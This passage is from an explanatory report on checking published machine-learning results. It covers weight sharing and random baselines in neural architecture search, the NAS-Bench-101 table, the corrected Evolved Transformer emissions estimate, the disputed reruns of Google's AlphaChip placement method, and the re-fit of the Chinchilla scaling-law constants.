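They also tested whether the bad scores harmed the search. With shared parameters, the best design from ten runs of ENAS had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random designs. When they gave ENAS the true scores and changed nothing else, the chance rose to 90%. This is strong evidence that ENAS's controller works and that weight sharing harms its search. The two versions were not matched for compute, though, because without the existing data every true score would have required training a network in full.

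In 2018 Gabriel Bender and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about the rankings, finding a strong correlation between scores with and without shared parameters. Yu and colleagues point out that Bender's team trained the shared network differently, by randomly dropping paths, and checked only a sample of designs. The failure may therefore come from how ENAS and similar methods train the shared parameters rather than from weight sharing in general.

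### Random search as a baseline

If the scores are unreliable, a complicated search may do no better than picking designs at random. The papers that introduced ENAS and DARTS include comparisons with random search, but the random searches used very little compute. The ENAS comparison used one random design, and the DARTS comparison used 24 on CIFAR-10. Such under-tuned baselines are common in other fields too.

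Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as they gave DARTS. In one version, which used early stopping, they trained many random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. This let them try more than 700 designs. Another version used weight sharing and picked designs at random instead of with a controller.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Who ran it | Search cost (GPU-days) | Average test error |
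|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Its developers | 5 | 2.76% |
| DARTS | Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search, 24 designs | DARTS's developers | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | Li and Talwalkar | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | Li and Talwalkar | 9.7 | 2.85% |

DARTS still beat random search, but its lead fell from 0.53 points to 0.27 against a stronger random-search baseline, and to 0.09 when random search used weight sharing. The 0.09-point gap overstates how well random search did, because the 2.85% error in the table was the best of six runs. Li and Talwalkar repeated the weight-sharing version five more times and got errors of up to 3.00%, with an average of 2.92% over all six runs. They had also tried several settings for this version before choosing one.

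In the same paper, Li and Talwalkar checked whether other people could repeat the searches in 12 papers that had presented new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. Six of the 12 came with code for the search, seven with code for evaluating the final design, and none with the random seeds. Their standard for exact reproducibility requires all of these and a record of any hyperparameter tuning, and none of the 12 met it.

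Failing that strict standard does not mean that a result is wrong. DARTS failed it, yet Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS came within 0.02 points of the published error. But when they trained the published ENAS design for a language task with the released code, they could not match the published score. The ENAS team later released new code and reported that it reproduced the result, but Li and Talwalkar had not checked that claim.

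Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods with an even simpler baseline, the average random design. For each method and each of five image datasets, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random designs from the same set of possibilities, and trained all the designs the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs were worse on average than the random ones. Only PDARTS beat random designs on all five datasets.

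On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement from any search was 0.69 points. Yang and colleagues then took eight random designs from the set DARTS uses and changed only the training recipe. The most elaborate recipe raised accuracy by over 3 points compared with the simplest. It included longer training, extra distortions of the training images and wider layers, so part of the gain came from a larger network. The best random design trained this way reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. If researchers train a new method with a better recipe and compare it with an older method's published accuracy, the new search can therefore appear better when it isn't.

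A search could also improve little on a random design, because experts had already restricted the DARTS set to designs that work well. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from this set and got accuracies between 96.18% and 97.56%.

The criticism in these studies applies mainly to low-compute searches over sets of designs that are nearly all good, and some readers go too far in concluding that architecture search is no better than chance. In their own statistical tests on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that ENAS and NAO, a method that learns to predict scores, beat random designs, though by less than half a point. Yang and colleagues included only methods that search in under four GPU-days, which left out the compute-heavy early searches. For NASNet, Zoph and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning found a design more than one point better than random search did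 with equal compute.

### Looking scores up in a table

Most researchers lacked the computing power to repeat a search often enough to settle such questions. In a post on AutoML.org, also titled *NAS-Bench-101*, one of the dataset's creators complained that academics cannot take part when an experiment needs 800 GPUs for weeks, and that even large companies don't repeat it.

NAS-Bench-101 is a tabular benchmark, a published table of training results for every design in a fixed set. A search program can look up each design's score in milliseconds instead of training it. Ying and colleagues allowed cells with up to seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation, which gives about 423,000 different designs. They trained each one three times at each of four lengths (4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs), or about five million training runs, using over 100 TPU-years. Each entry also records the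 training time, so a simulated search can stop at a realistic limit on total training time.

Ying and colleagues used the table to run each of several search methods 500 times, which would otherwise have taken over 900 TPU-years. The best methods matched random search's final result in about a fifth of the time, then kept improving. This supports the view that search works when the scores are reliable. Every method here uses the same training recipe, so the recipe cannot explain differences between them.

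The table has limits, and its creators state most of them:

- It covers only CIFAR-10 and small cells. The best design in it reaches 94.32%, less than the worst of Yang's 214 random designs, which had a better recipe and a different set of operations.
- Every design uses the same hyperparameters, which Ying and colleagues chose by testing 50 random designs. A design that needs a different learning rate gets an unfairly low score. On a smaller dataset where they could tune each design separately, the ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92).
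- It cannot directly test methods that use weight sharing, because those methods have to train a shared network and the table holds only separately trained ones.
- The ranking of search methods can depend on how the program describes a design. One method, TPE, did no better than random search with the standard description, but overtook two of the leading methods with another.

Later benchmarks dealt with some of this. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers only 15,625 designs, but gives results on three datasets and can test weight-sharing methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) describes NAS-Bench-1Shot1, which reuses the NAS-Bench-101 table. Researchers train a shared network whose paths correspond to designs in that table, then look up the recorded performance of the path the method chose.

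### The energy dispute

In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that the architecture search that produced the Evolved Transformer, a language model, emitted 284,019 kg of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars emit in their lifetimes. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the figure at 3,200 kg, which is 88 times less and a little under the emissions of three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back.

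Both estimates follow from the same arithmetic:

energy (kWh) = hours × processors × average power per processor (watts) × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions (kg) = energy × kg of CO₂ per kWh

Strubell's team assumed that the search ran on P100 graphics processors in a data centre with the American average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.58. PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Google had run the search on its own TPUs in a more efficient data centre. The team's larger error was to assume much more computation per training step than the search needed. The search had used a proxy task, with smaller models and smaller batches than the full-size Evolved Transformer.

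| Reason for the difference | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller models during the search | 2.3 |
| Smaller batches | 8 |
| Google's processors and data centre | 5 |
| All three | 88 (before rounding) |

Misunderstanding the proxy task accounts for a factor of about 18 in the 88-fold overestimate. The 2019 estimate would still have been too high by that factor if someone had run the same search on P100s in an average American data centre. The remaining factor of 5 comes from the data centre and equipment Google used, so it would not carry over to someone else's hardware.

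Patterson and colleagues could correct the estimate because three of them, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le, had carried out the search. They had the best information, but they also had an interest in a low figure, and outsiders have to rely largely on their account. Patterson's team acknowledges that papers rarely report all the details needed for such an estimate, and that these are hard to recover later. Strubell's team tried to measure carefully the resources used in published work and still got the figure wrong, because it depended on details that were easy to miss or unreported.

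The correction did not replace the original figure everywhere. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of emissions from machine learning, repeats the 284,019 kg and the comparison with five cars in its review of earlier work.

Patterson and colleagues also argue that a search can save more emissions than it produces, since it runs once and people can use the resulting design many times. They estimate that using the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had produced. This assumes that Google would otherwise have trained Meena with the original Transformer. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the Evolved Transformer was about 1.3 times as fast as the original at the same quality, and that Primer, found by a different search in 2021, was 4.2 times as fast.

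### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

The tables are still used, including in research on other subjects. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on general optimization methods, includes both NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 among its test problems. It swaps the size limits of NAS-Bench-101, giving nine nodes and seven connections instead of seven nodes and nine connections.

Much of the newer work uses large language models to propose or modify designs, which purpose-built controllers used to do. *From Memorization to Creativity* (January 2026) treats the language model as the designer. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (April 2026) gives it a narrower role, alongside transformations taken from existing code. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (July 2026) and *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026) use agents, which carry out many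 steps by themselves. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (January 2026) applies the idea outside network design, searching for good reasoning paths in a language model.

A language model may propose better designs than Zoph and Le's controller did, but someone still has to train and score them. Its training data may also include descriptions of successful architectures, so a fair baseline would need to separate the search's contribution from that of the training data.

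## Google's chip-placement method and the disputed rerun

A university team tried to check a Google method for laying out computer chips, but it had none of the company's own chip designs, whereas researchers who checked architecture search could use the same images as the original studies. The team also had only part of the code and used fewer processors than Google had. In most of its tests, the method performed worse than older ones. Google's researchers replied that the team had not run the method properly, and the two sides have disagreed since 2023 about whether the result counts against the original claim.

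### How the method works

Engineers design a chip in blocks. A block can contain millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates, and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger components, such as memories. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros. Poor positions lengthen the wires, which wastes power and delays signals, or crowd more wires into an area than it can hold. Designers only learn how good a placement is after commercial software has placed the standard cells and planned the wiring, which can take up to 72 hours.

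Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, treated the task as a game for a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent's neural network puts the macros onto a grid one at a time, starting with the largest. A simple physical simulation then positions clusters of standard cells by pulling connected parts together and pushing overlapping parts away from each other. Only then does the agent receive a reward:

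*R* = −wire length − λ × congestion − γ × density

The program estimates wire length by adding, for each set of connected components, the width and height of the smallest rectangle that encloses them. Congestion estimates the demand for wiring space in the most crowded grid cells, density measures how full the cells are, and λ and γ are weights. The proxy cost is the negative of this reward, so a lower cost is better. It takes little enough computation to be calculated tens of thousands of times, but like the shortened training runs in architecture search, it can rank designs in the wrong order.

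The agent pre-trains on some blocks, then fine-tunes on the new one. For the main results, it pre-trained on 20 blocks from Google's TPU chips using 20 GPUs for 48 hours, then fine-tuned on each of five other TPU blocks using 16 GPUs for up to six hours. That is 960 GPU-hours of pre-training and at most 96 for each new block, far less compute than the other original experiments described so far used.

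The agent's layouts had a smaller worst timing violation than those by Google's engineers in all five blocks. They had shorter wires in three blocks and used less power in three, but had a larger total timing violation in three. RePlAce, a leading academic placement program, produced layouts that broke Google's timing or congestion limits in three of the five blocks.

The paper's other baseline was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every improvement and sometimes keeps a change that makes the layout worse, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Mirhoseini and colleagues ran it with 80 combinations of settings and seeds for 18 hours each and took the best results. On average, annealing's wire length was still 14.4% higher than the agent's and its congestion was 24.1% higher. Counting one GPU as ten CPUs, they gave annealing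 2,880 CPU-hours and the agent 1,920. The agent's figure excludes pre-training, which adds 19,200 CPU-hours by the same conversion, though a company could use one pre-training run for many blocks.

### What Google released

Google posted a preprint in April 2020 and published the *Nature* paper in June 2021, both without code or the TPU blocks. In January 2022 it released a code repository called Circuit Training. The function that positions the standard cells and the one that calculates the proxy cost came only as compiled programs that outsiders could run but not read. The repository included one example chip, an open-source processor called Ariane.

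In 2024 Google released a checkpoint pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The critics date the release to August, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced it in September, along with the method's new name, AlphaChip. By February 2025 the repository also contained scripts and guidance for pre-training.

Google's researchers call the method fully open source, while their critics say neither the code nor the data is fully available. Anyone can read and change the reinforcement-learning code, but nobody outside Google can repeat the main experiment, because Google has not released the TPU blocks.

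### The 2023 assessment

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran Circuit Training on chip designs that other researchers could obtain. They worked out how the two compiled functions behaved and wrote open versions of them. They also wrote their own simulated annealing program, following *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished internal Google study. Unlike Google's version of annealing, this program could move a macro to a distant position or shuffle several macros at once.

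The main tests used three open processor designs: Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. Cheng and colleagues prepared each in two manufacturing technologies, 45 and 12 nanometres, which gave six cases. They then used commercial software to take each case through to finished wiring, so they could compare final chip quality as well as proxy cost. The baselines included RePlAce, annealing, Cadence's commercial placer and layouts by human experts.

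Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five. On the 45 nm BlackParrot, the finished wiring was 36.8 metres long with Google's method, 30.9 with annealing, 25.9 with the human layout and 23.1 with the commercial placer. Google's method had a smaller total timing violation than annealing in four cases, and on the 45 nm Ariane it had better timing than every other method and the human expert. Annealing had the lower proxy cost on each of 17 older public circuits.

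Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the proxy cost predicts final quality. They took 15 Ariane layouts with low proxy costs and used Kendall's tau, the measure used in the architecture-search studies, to compare their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking on each final measure. Tau was 0.26 for wire length and 0.05 for both power and total timing violation. With only 15 layouts, even 0.26 can't be reliably distinguished from zero. Google's researchers objected that the team gave no reason for considering only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, a limit that excluded most of the study's own results. But an optimizer must choose among layouts with low proxy costs at the end of a run.

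The team found several differences between the paper and the code. The paper gives 0.01 for both of the weights λ and γ, while the code's defaults are 0.5 and 1.0, and a Google engineer advised the team to use 0.5 for both. Someone reimplementing the method from the paper alone would therefore have weighted the goals differently. The code also used rough positions from a commercial tool when grouping the standard cells, a step missing from the paper. The wiring was 7% to 10% shorter with these positions than with meaningless ones.

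Two other tests did not confirm this last finding. Google's researchers removed the initial positions on one TPU block, and the results did not get worse. When the San Diego team repeated its own test in 2025 with newer code, longer training and a 7 nm Ariane, the real positions gave no advantage. The team's first result may have come from the older code, the shorter training or chance.

### Google's objections and the second assessment

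In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean argued that the 2023 study had tested a weakened version of their method. The San Diego team answered with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which an IEEE journal accepted in December 2025. The table compares the conditions.

| | *Nature* paper | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
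|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's checkpoint, and the team's own on variants of the test chips |
| Experience collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on the test chip | Until improvement stopped, up to 6 hours | 200 iterations | Usually 400 iterations |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Goldie and colleagues called pre-training the method's key advantage and compared leaving it out to judging AlphaGo without letting it see a game of Go. In their test on Ariane, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained agent reached in six. The critics replied that the repository had no pre-training scripts in 2023 and that, according to its documentation, training from scratch on Ariane matched or beat the paper's results. Goldie and colleagues say the code always supported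 pre-training, because pre-training only means running the program on several blocks.

The new results show that the objection had merit. Starting from Google's checkpoint gave a proxy cost 8% to 15% lower than training from scratch on BlackParrot in all three technologies, and on MemPool Group at 45 and 12 nm. It made much less difference on Ariane. Annealing still beat the checkpoint on BlackParrot in all three technologies, by 9% to 17%, but the checkpoint beat annealing in the two MemPool Group cases.

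**Experience collectors** are CPU processes that use the current network to produce trial layouts for training the network on GPUs. The 2023 study used about a twentieth as many as Google did. The critics cite a 2022 paper by Google researchers as evidence that extra collectors only make training faster. This is plausible if each iteration waits for a fixed number of layouts, as Circuit Training's settings suggest, because fewer collectors would then take longer to produce the same amount of data. The updated study nevertheless raised the number of collectors to 256.

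Goldie and colleagues cite the same 2022 paper for the opposite point, since it found that more GPUs gave better final layouts. But that experiment used at most eight GPUs, so it did not test going from eight to 16. The paper attributes the gain mainly to the larger batch of 1,024 examples that eight GPUs allowed. Cheng and colleagues used eight GPUs with that batch size, which the *Nature* paper also used.

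The updated study used half as many processors as Google but ran them for much longer. Fine-tuning on the 45 nm Ariane took 36 hours on eight GPUs, or 289 GPU-hours, compared with at most 96 per block in the *Nature* paper. Both used Nvidia GPUs of the same generation, so the updated study's total compute was about three times as large, and it used "less compute" only in the sense that fewer processors ran at once. The critics' claim that no gap remains on this point goes slightly too far, because they have not run the original configuration.

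A training run has converged when further training no longer improves it. Goldie and colleagues examined the four training curves that the 2023 team had posted for its main tests. In two runs, the error jumped partway through, and the other two were still improving when training stopped. The 2023 team had trained for 200 iterations, as Google's documentation suggested. It later doubled that number in most runs and reran those that failed.

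Even with longer training, two runs with the same machine, chip, settings and seed could end differently, one converging and the other failing to learn. If a method sometimes fails by chance, a single failed run is poor evidence that it cannot handle a chip. But a user would also have to pay for the failed runs, so the unreliability is a fair criticism of the method.

Wiring problems appear at lower densities in modern chips, so Goldie and colleagues said the proxy cost might need different weights for 45 and 12 nm designs. The updated study added the three processors in an academic 7 nm technology and converted Google's 7 nm Ariane example for use with other tools. The Ariane example is more relevant to the objection, because the academic technology is a research model that no factory uses.

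Goldie and colleagues also objected to the commercial baseline because it is closed software and the version tested was newer than their method. The critics then ran versions from 2019 onwards on one chip and got similar results from all of them. In May 2020, Google's researchers ran their own blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. Their method beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. Licence terms prevent them from publishing the details.

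### What the new tests found

The updated study used a stronger annealing program, which runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses them nine times to copy the best eight layouts over the others. Compared with the 2023 version, it used a quarter of the processor threads and reduced the proxy cost by 9% on average across the three 45 nm chips. Each search finished within 12 hours on one CPU server.

Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip with Google's checkpoint in six of nine cases, and shorter finished wiring in seven. The paper counts six cases in which AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation, but its printed figures appear to support only five. Human experts beat AlphaChip on final quality in five of the six BlackParrot and MemPool Group cases.

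The test on Google's 7 nm Ariane was the most informative because Google had published a proxy cost for it. The wire lengths below are estimates made after standard-cell placement, because the public files lack the data needed to finish the chip design.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's published run | 0.787 | Not given | Not given |
| AlphaChip from scratch | 0.772 | 0.96 | 37.9 |
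| AlphaChip from Google's checkpoint | 0.761 | 0.94 | 55.2 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 | 11.1 |
| Commercial placer | 0.946 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 | Not given |

Both AlphaChip runs beat Google's published figure, so the critics' set-up was good enough to get normal performance from the method on this chip. Annealing's lead in proxy cost is small, about as large as the variation between seeds on a similar chip, but its 14% lead in wire length is much clearer. The commercial placer had the shortest wires but a far worse proxy cost than AlphaChip.

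Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of seeds on the academic 7 nm version of Ariane, using nine runs of AlphaChip and ten of annealing. The average proxy cost was 0.949 for AlphaChip and 0.926 for annealing, with a standard deviation of 0.010 for each, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Annealing's finished wiring was also 11% shorter on average. But these AlphaChip runs started from scratch, and the study gives only single results for the checkpoint, which is the version Google prefers, so the evidence about that version is statistically weaker.

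A new correlation test with 30 layouts gave a somewhat better picture of the proxy cost. Tau was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, so the proxy put about 70% and 66% of pairs in the right order. For total timing violation, tau was 0.09, hardly better than guessing. Goldie and colleagues reply that training targets are often only weakly related to the real goal, as when a language model learns to guess the next word. Weak correlation alone therefore can't show that a method fails, though their reply doesn't show that a particular target is good enough. *DiversePlace* (November 2026) still describes reinforcement learning for this task as driven by imperfect proxies, and responds by keeping several promising layouts for further testing.

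Fine-tuning on the 45 nm BlackParrot took 21,507 CPU-hours and annealing took 896, counting one GPU as ten CPUs, as the *Nature* paper does. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, fine-tuning would cost about $2,100 and annealing about $36. A 2026 paper on the same task, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, also criticises AlphaChip for needing too many trial layouts to learn.

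### What is still unconfirmed

The San Diego team could test Google's checkpoint but could not repeat the pre-training that produced it. Following advice from the 2022 Google paper, the team instead pre-trained on seven variants of each Ariane design, made by flipping the block or moving its external connections, and then fine-tuned on the original. The result was worse than with Google's checkpoint. This approach also took about as long to reach a good layout as training from scratch, whereas the Google paper had reported a fivefold difference.

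Pre-training did help on a much larger design with 532 macros, which the team made by joining four copies of Google's Ariane. AlphaChip failed when trained from scratch but succeeded after pre-training on smaller versions of the design. Starting from Google's checkpoint worked better still, giving a proxy cost of 0.707, but took 189 hours. Annealing reached a lower cost, 0.693, in ten hours. Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros, so the size alone should not have been a problem.

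When Cheng and colleagues tried to pre-train on variants of the 45 nm MemPool Group, training succeeded with sets of three and four variants but failed with every set of five or seven. They don't establish how much more computing or how many more iterations a varied set would need. They list the method's ability to scale and its pre-training procedure as unconfirmed, and as of November 2025 they knew of no published reproduction by outsiders. Google's checkpoint may suit TPU blocks better than these processors. The Decoder reported that Google recommends pre-training on a user's own blocks, the step the team found hardest to get working.

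Google now also recommends a newer program for positioning the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main tests because they wanted to assess the 2021 claims, so their results do not establish how good Google's current system is.

### Markov's critique and *Nature*'s investigation

Igor Markov, a chip-layout specialist, collected the case against the paper in *The False Dawn* (2023). *Communications of the ACM* published a later version in November 2024. He argued that the six-hour claim left out pre-training and that five blocks were too few for measurements as noisy as timing. He also thought Google had weakened both software baselines by leaving long-distance moves out of its annealing program and by running RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its developers had designed it for individual cells. Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported that RePlAce did better with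 the clusters.

Markov gave particular weight to the agreement between the 2023 assessment and *Stronger Baselines*, a study that had access to 20 TPU blocks and found little benefit from pre-training. This agreement is hard to use as evidence because Goldie and colleagues dispute the study. According to them, a Google committee reviewed it in 2022 and decided that its experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say that simple scripts gave much better results for their method than the study reported, and that Markov was one of its authors and did not disclose this.

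Most people in the dispute have some interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own work, and they say Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the San Diego studies, helped develop RePlAce and supervised Markov's doctorate. Markov says Kahng also reviewed the *Nature* paper. The San Diego results can be judged separately from these interests because the code and data are public and other researchers have independently replicated the annealing results.

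*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023 saying that it was investigating, and arranged a second peer review. Goldie and colleagues report that it ended in their favour in April 2024. They quote an editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting", but the editor's words are known only through them. In September 2024 the journal published an addendum and removed the note. The investigation ended before the updated assessment, so it could not cover the newer tests.

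Google's strongest practical evidence is that it has used AlphaChip layouts in real products, including 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive TPU generations. Goldie and colleagues say the method beat human experts by a wider margin each time. Markov suggested that Google might be using an inferior method out of loyalty to its own research. Goldie and colleagues reject this as absurd, given what the chips are worth to the company. Production use is good evidence that the layouts are acceptable, but it does not show that they are better than those modern annealing would produce on the same blocks, because Google has published no such comparison.

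### What a rerun with less compute can refute

The rerun of Google's chip-placement method used a smaller computing budget than the original experiments. If extra computing never makes the result worse, the quality measured in the rerun is a minimum for what the method can reach with the original budget. A high score in the rerun therefore supports the original claim, but a low score doesn't refute it, because the method might have done better with the full budget.

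A low score is evidence against the method itself if *Q* has stopped rising by *b*. Researchers can test this by running the method at several budgets and checking whether the scores level off. They can also first repeat a case where the original authors published a figure. If the smaller set-up matches that figure, lack of compute is no longer a good explanation for the method losing in that case.

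The 2023 assessment did not pre-train the method, and two of its four posted training curves were still improving. Google engineers had run one Ariane case themselves and got a similar curve, but they also trained from scratch. The study therefore supported only the narrower conclusion that the method failed at the budget tested. It could fairly report that Google's released code, used as documented, performed worse than annealing. Readers who concluded that the *Nature* result was false went further than the evidence allowed.

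The updated assessment supports a stronger conclusion for Google's Ariane than for MemPool Group. On Ariane, the rerun did better than the published figure but still worse than annealing. MemPool Group has no published figure to compare against, and training on it sometimes failed altogether, so more compute might still change that result.

The answer also depends on the exact claim. The updated study counts heavily against the claim that reinforcement learning finds better layouts than annealing with the same compute, because annealing won on BlackParrot with about a twenty-fourth of the compute. Giving AlphaChip more processors would only make that comparison worse for it. The study doesn't rule out that AlphaChip would eventually win with enough compute, but that claim is much less useful to a chip designer. Outsiders have published no test, at any level of compute, of the original claim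 that an agent pre-trained on TPU blocks does well on other TPU blocks.

A full experiment to settle the dispute would use Google's original configuration, with pre-training on 20 varied blocks, 16 GPUs, 512 collectors and training to convergence. It would run several seeds on both TPU blocks and public chips, give the current annealing program the same total compute, and judge the results by the finished chips. Someone outside both groups should run it. The obstacle is access to the TPU blocks. At the updated study's cloud price of about $2.13 per GPU-hour, pre-training would cost only about $2,000 and each fine-tuning run about $200, with the CPU servers extra.

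Google could do a cheaper version alone. The annealing program is public and takes under 12 hours on one server, which costs less than $40 per block. Google already has AlphaChip layouts for its TPU blocks, so it could run annealing on the same blocks and publish the final measurements as ratios, as Cheng and colleagues did to protect confidential details of their 12 nm chips. AlphaChip would have had Google's pre-training and full computing budget, so a weakened rerun of AlphaChip could not explain a win for annealing.

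## Scaling laws checked without retraining the models

The argument over Google's chip-placement method is still open partly because outsiders don't have the TPU blocks. They have made more progress on a dispute about how large to make language models. Outsiders needed only a figure from the paper to find an error in a published formula, and a university team used models of under a billion parameters to explain why two such formulas conflicted.

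Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of text used to train it. Companies use them to plan training runs that they can afford only once.

### The formula and the best ratio

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate its loss, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. A lower loss means better prediction. The formula in dispute gives the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters after training on *D* tokens:

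*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data. Researchers train many models, record *N*, *D* and *L* for each, and fit the five constants to these values.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a compute budget of *C* operations fixes the product of size and data: *C* ≈ 6*ND*. A larger model must therefore train on less text. The loss is lowest when shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

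α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

Combining the two equations gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

*D*/*N* = (β*B*/α*A*)^(2/(α+β)) × (*C*/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

The best model size grows in proportion to *C*^*a*, where *a* = β/(α+β), and the best amount of data grows in proportion to *C*^(1−*a*). If α and β are equal, *a* is 0.5 and the best ratio of data to model size is the same for every compute budget.

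### Two conflicting laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a law in which model size should grow much faster than data as compute increases. They measured an exponent *a* of 0.88 for the growth of model size with compute, and adjusted it to 0.73 after estimating how much compute each run would have needed with a smaller batch. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, which makes *a* 0.5. The table shows what each law implies for someone with ten times as much compute.

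| Law | Exponent *a* | Model grows by | Data grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, measured | 0.88 | 7.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Kaplan, adjusted | 0.73 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

These differences become large at high budgets. Hoffmann's team tested its law by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. For the same budget, Kaplan's adjusted law gives a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens.

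Developers had followed the older law. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-3 at about 1.7 tokens per parameter and DeepMind's Gopher at about one. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and did better on a wide range of tests. This was good evidence that the newer law led to better models, but did not explain what had gone wrong in 2020.

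### Recovering the data from a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, trained models of varying sizes on fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula above to their results. The first two methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter. The third gave a much higher ratio, and the paper did not include a table of the runs, which would have let readers find out why.

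The original Chinchilla paper included a scatter plot of its training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, converted the plot to a format that stores each point's position and colour as text. The position gave the model's size and training compute, and the colour gave the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five with unusually high losses, and fitted the original paper's formula to the other 240.

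| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| *B* | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget | 93 | 59 | 18 |
| Best model at that budget | 32 billion parameters | 41 billion | 73 billion |

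The last two rows follow from the constants. Chinchilla's budget was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.88 × 10²³ operations. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, the first factor in the ratio formula is about 0.59 and the second about 100, which gives 59 tokens per parameter. With the new constants, the factors are about 70 and 0.26, which gives 18. Besiroglu and colleagues cite rounder ratios of about 70 and 20. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the new fit but not with Hoffmann's.

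Rounding caused part of the error. The more precise constants were still in comments in the paper's source file, which anyone could download. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because *D* is so large. That adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, several times the error in reading the colours.

The remaining error came from the program that searched for the best constants. It stops when further changes barely reduce the misfit between formula and data. Hoffmann's team averaged the misfit over the runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. Rounding damaged the fit more, but stopping early had a larger effect on the best ratio. Without the early stop, that ratio would have been 18 instead of 59.

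The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. The paper put *a* between 0.454 and 0.455, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which makes a comparable interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the published interval would have required about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. They had calculated the intervals by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data. In each refit, the program stopped before the constants had moved far from their starting values, so the results were nearly identical.

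Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed this explanation after the first version of the re-analysis appeared. The recovered data were incomplete and slightly inaccurate, so without his confirmation, the poor fit could have been due to the copying.

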